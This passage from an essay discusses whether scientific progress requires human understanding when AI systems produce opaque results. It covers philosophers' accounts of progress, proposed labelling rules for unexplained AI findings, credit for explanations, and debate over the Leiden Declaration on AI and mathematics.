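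Shalyt and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that machines could develop a kind of mathematics that they can pass to one another but not explain to people, so that attempts at human understanding "might just slow down progress". They offer this as a provocation and reply that physics would still need explicit theories that experiments can refute. They also see a problem in recognising when such a discovery had happened.

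People could recognise some such discoveries by their effects. If the machines' mathematics led to a material that superconducts at room temperature, people could test a sample. If the mathematics had no consequences that people could test, use or appreciate, it is hard to see what they would lose if it were delayed.

### Machines that understand on people's behalf

Perhaps science needs understanding, but not necessarily by humans. Discussion of this question usually starts with the philosopher Paul Humphreys's book *Extending Ourselves* (2004), which argues that computers extend human abilities much as telescopes extend sight. Humphreys called a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. He later added a stronger version for processes whose steps no human could ever know in full.

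Science now commonly relies on calculations too long for any person to check. The fastest computers do about a billion billion calculations a second. A person checking one calculation per second would need more than 30 billion years to check one second of that work. Humphreys concluded that a theory of scientific knowledge can no longer consider only what individual humans can follow.

His argument is about knowledge, and extending it to understanding takes another step. If understanding is a set of abilities, as several philosophers hold, then a machine could have it. Scientists already depend on one another's understanding, since no physicist grasps every part of a large particle detector. They might depend in the same way on a machine that understands something they don't.

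Heidari and Mohseni reply that a human expert can answer questions and colleagues can hold her to account. If nobody understands what an AI has produced, the community has a gap that a colleague who understood it would fill. They consider the objection that people have always lost understanding, since few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. In those cases, they say, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as the specialists who write the software. An AI can take over a task, including the checking, without anyone keeping the understanding that used to go with it.

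The point about questions is weaker than it looks, because people can question an AI too, and may get better answers than from a busy colleague. Heidari and Mohseni seem aware of this. They allow that AI systems might one day earn a standing in science like that of human members, and say that their conclusion would survive it. By their definition, science aims at human understanding, so a machine's understanding can't fulfil the aim. That settles nothing by itself, because someone who disagrees will reject the definition. Their case depends on why human understanding matters, and they give three reasons:

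- Understanding is worth having for its own sake.
- People who understand can notice and correct failures, including failures of the machines they rely on.
- A society can't really decide for itself what to do with knowledge that it is unable to question.

People cannot delegate the first of these benefits, just as they cannot have a friend enjoy a concert for them. A machine could supply much of the second. If the farmer's weather box understood fog, it could warn her when a new road or the felling of a wood was about to make its forecasts unreliable. She would still need a way to tell whether its warnings were sound, and a plan for when it stopped working. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this reason would matter less if people could independently confirm that AI systems were reliable and pursued human ends. The third reason would remain, though it applies more strongly to a vaccine or a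 power grid than to the zeros of the zeta function.

Leaving understanding to machines also poses a practical problem. According to Jeannot, hardware becomes obsolete in three to five years, while a trained scientist may work and teach for thirty. If an AI can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, a university will be tempted to train fewer students, and in time too few people may know enough to judge the AI's work. He offers no measurements to support this forecast.

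### What counts as progress

Philosophers have a related dispute about what counts as scientific progress. Alexander Bird holds that an episode in science is progress precisely when it ends with more scientific knowledge than it began with. Finnur Dellsén (2016), in *Scientific Progress*, holds that progress depends on whether scientists have come to grasp how to explain or predict more things correctly.

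One of Dellsén's cases is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in water. In 1905 Einstein explained it by supposing that moving molecules were hitting the grains. The evidence for molecules was still in dispute, and Jean Perrin's decisive measurements came a few years later. Dellsén says that understanding grew in 1905, before anyone knew that the explanation was correct. In the other direction, a correlation that holds by pure accident adds to knowledge but helps nobody to understand anything. The two accounts seem to give these verdicts:

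| Episode | Bird | Dellsén |
|---|---|---|
| Balmer's formula passes its test on new lines | Progress | Progress, because physicists can predict more lines |
| Einstein explains Brownian motion | Little progress until the evidence arrives | Progress at once |
| Someone establishes an accidental correlation | A little progress | No progress |
| Lean accepts the Riemann proof | Great progress | Little progress until people can explain or extend it |

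The word "predict" in Dellsén's definition makes AlphaFold a difficult case. Biologists can now obtain the shapes of millions of proteins by running a program, much as the farmer uses her box. If running a program counts as grasping how to predict, many opaque models bring progress on Dellsén's account as well as on Bird's. Otherwise, AlphaFold's predictions were hardly progress until people learned something from them, which few biologists would accept.

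Emmerson, in *Understanding and scientific progress*, objects that the account gives no role to justification, so a field could make progress by guessing a correct explanation with no evidence for it. Park (2017), in *Does Scientific Progress Consist in Increasing Knowledge or Understanding?*, argues that understanding can't account for progress if scientists need only accept a theory, meaning they work with it without believing it.

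In *The Noetic Approach*, Dellsén holds that scientists make progress on a subject when they publicly share information that enables people to understand it better. This version fits the Riemann code better, because other mathematicians began to extract explanations from it on the day it appeared. It also implies that a company that found an explanation and kept it secret would make no progress, however well its own staff understood the result.

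Both accounts are partly right, and science may have more than one kind of progress. Heidari and Mohseni, who follow Dellsén, call a result that nobody can explain "potential" progress. The term fits what such a result adds to understanding, but it is an odd description of lemon juice, which emptied the navy's scurvy wards more than a century before anyone knew about vitamins.

### Labels and emergencies

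The practical proposals matter more than the definitions. Heidari and Mohseni want scientists to separate verified findings, whose correctness someone has checked, from understood findings, which members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. They propose four rules:

1. A paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any human can explain why it holds.
2. An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
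3. Funders pay for the work of explaining such findings, and institutions give credit for it.
4. Explanation comes first where failure would be costly or hard to reverse, where many other findings depend on the result, or where it affects decisions about what science is for.

The first rule would take little effort to follow. Drug labels already do something similar when they list a drug's mechanism as unknown. But authors will want to say that they understand their results. Understanding also comes in degrees, so a yes-or-no label would hide a good deal. Heidari and Mohseni answer that reviewers and colleagues can expose a false claim of understanding by asking questions, whereas nobody can see whether an author used AI in private.

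The second rule resembles what number theorists did for decades when they wrote "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" at the top of a theorem. The rule would become useless if people applied it too widely. Suppose that each paper relies directly on 20 earlier results, and that 2 per cent of all results are unexplained. The chance that a paper relies directly on at least one unexplained result is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. If each of those 20 results relies on another 20, the paper relies indirectly on 400 results, and the chance that at least one of them is unexplained is over 99.9 per cent. Nearly every paper would carry the warning, and readers would ignore it. So the rule should probably cover only direct dependence.

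An example with invented numbers shows why the fourth rule makes sense. A team can spend a year either looking for a new drug or working out how an old one works. The search has a 1 in 10 chance of finding a drug that saves 500 lives a year, and the explanation has a 1 in 10 chance of revealing a danger that kills 20 people a year. On average, the search would save 50 lives a year and the explanation only 2. But if 50 other treatments work the same way and share the same danger, the explanation would save about 100 on average and be the better choice.

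For emergencies, Heidari and Mohseni propose an "urgent-need track" on which researchers could leave the investigation and its interpretation entirely to AI. The stakes would have to be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives would have to decide democratically to use the track, and the researchers would have to disclose what they had done. Explaining the results would then take priority, and people would control the goals throughout. Doctors would not need the track to use a drug that had passed its trials but whose effect was unexplained, because the ordinary rules already allow that.

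Emergencies leave little time for a democratic decision, so governments would probably have to agree on the conditions in advance. It is also easy to promise an explanation later and then forget. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that the rules would not bind AI companies, which now produce many of the unexplained results.

### Credit for explanations

Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, wants universities to reward what he calls motivated explanations (*If math is more than proof*, 2026). He contrasts these with proofs, which can begin with a definition that seems to come from nowhere and in which every statement must be correct. A motivated explanation should introduce a new idea only after the reader has seen the problem it solves, and it can begin with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong. It should also explain why the theorem was worth stating.

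A motivated explanation of the Riemann proof, for instance, would first show where Stepanov's method breaks down for whole numbers, so that readers would know what the long chain of theta lifts was for before they reached it.

Mathematicians have not usually rewarded exposition, which G. H. Hardy called "work for second-rate minds". Timothy Gowers spent roughly half his working time for about five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, and said he would probably not have had the chance without his Fields Medal. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis explains why the system of rewarding theorems lasted. Much of the value lay in new concepts, and solving a famous problem almost always required one, so rewarding theorems rewarded concepts too. Now that AI proves theorems, a proof is no longer good evidence that anyone has had a new idea.

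The main drawback of Sanderson's proposal is that it relies on people's judgement. Anyone can find out whether a theorem has a proof, and Bessis credits this with protecting mathematics from arbitrary decisions and favouritism. Sanderson accepts that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations", but thinks readers can usually tell whether an explanation makes clear where each idea came from.

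AI already writes both proofs and explanations, so if universities counted motivated explanations, they might soon receive thousands written by machines. They could ask candidates to defend their explanations in person and apply them to a new case, though this would take far longer than counting papers. The proposal would still be worthwhile if it persuaded more specialists to spend a year on a proof that another person or an AI had found.

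### The Leiden Declaration

The most widely supported proposal, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), appeared on 2 June, before the autumn's results. It followed a conference of about 60 people in Leiden the previous September. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 3,300 people signed it within about two months. It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, keep responsibility for correctness in human hands, and credit the earlier work that AI systems draw on. It asks professional bodies to insist on peer review instead of press releases, and to set standards for automated results, which might require a human description of the central arguments. It also asks mathematicians to consider whether keeping their values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results".

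Gowers attended the conference but had not signed the Leiden Declaration by the end of July. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he writes that this is not mainly because of any concrete disagreement, but he does object to the passage that reserves credit and responsibility for humans. He argues that if an AI read the literature, chose a problem, solved it and formalised the solution, a human would have nothing left to take credit or responsibility for. Hales declined to endorse the Declaration for the same reason, and OpenAI holds that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would be misleading.

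Harris, who helped write the Declaration, answers in Silicon Reckoner that authorship is a social convention that people settle through politics, not logic. He points out that after gas leaked from a tank at Bhopal, courts spent decades deciding who was responsible, and nobody suggested that the tank was.

Both sides have a point, and separating credit from responsibility could settle much of their disagreement. A paper could record that an AI found the proof and also name a person who takes responsibility for it. This would be more honest than listing a human author who did little, and readers would still know whom to ask about a mistake.

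But a rule about authorship would do little to improve understanding, since a person can take responsibility for a theorem that nobody can explain. Requiring a description of the central arguments would help much more, but it would also delay some results. Two weeks after the release of the Riemann proof, the hardest part still had no readable account, so a journal that applied the rule strictly could not yet have published a theorem that anyone with the right computer could check. The journal would probably do better to publish such a proof with a label saying that nobody can explain it yet, and to invite specialists to do so.
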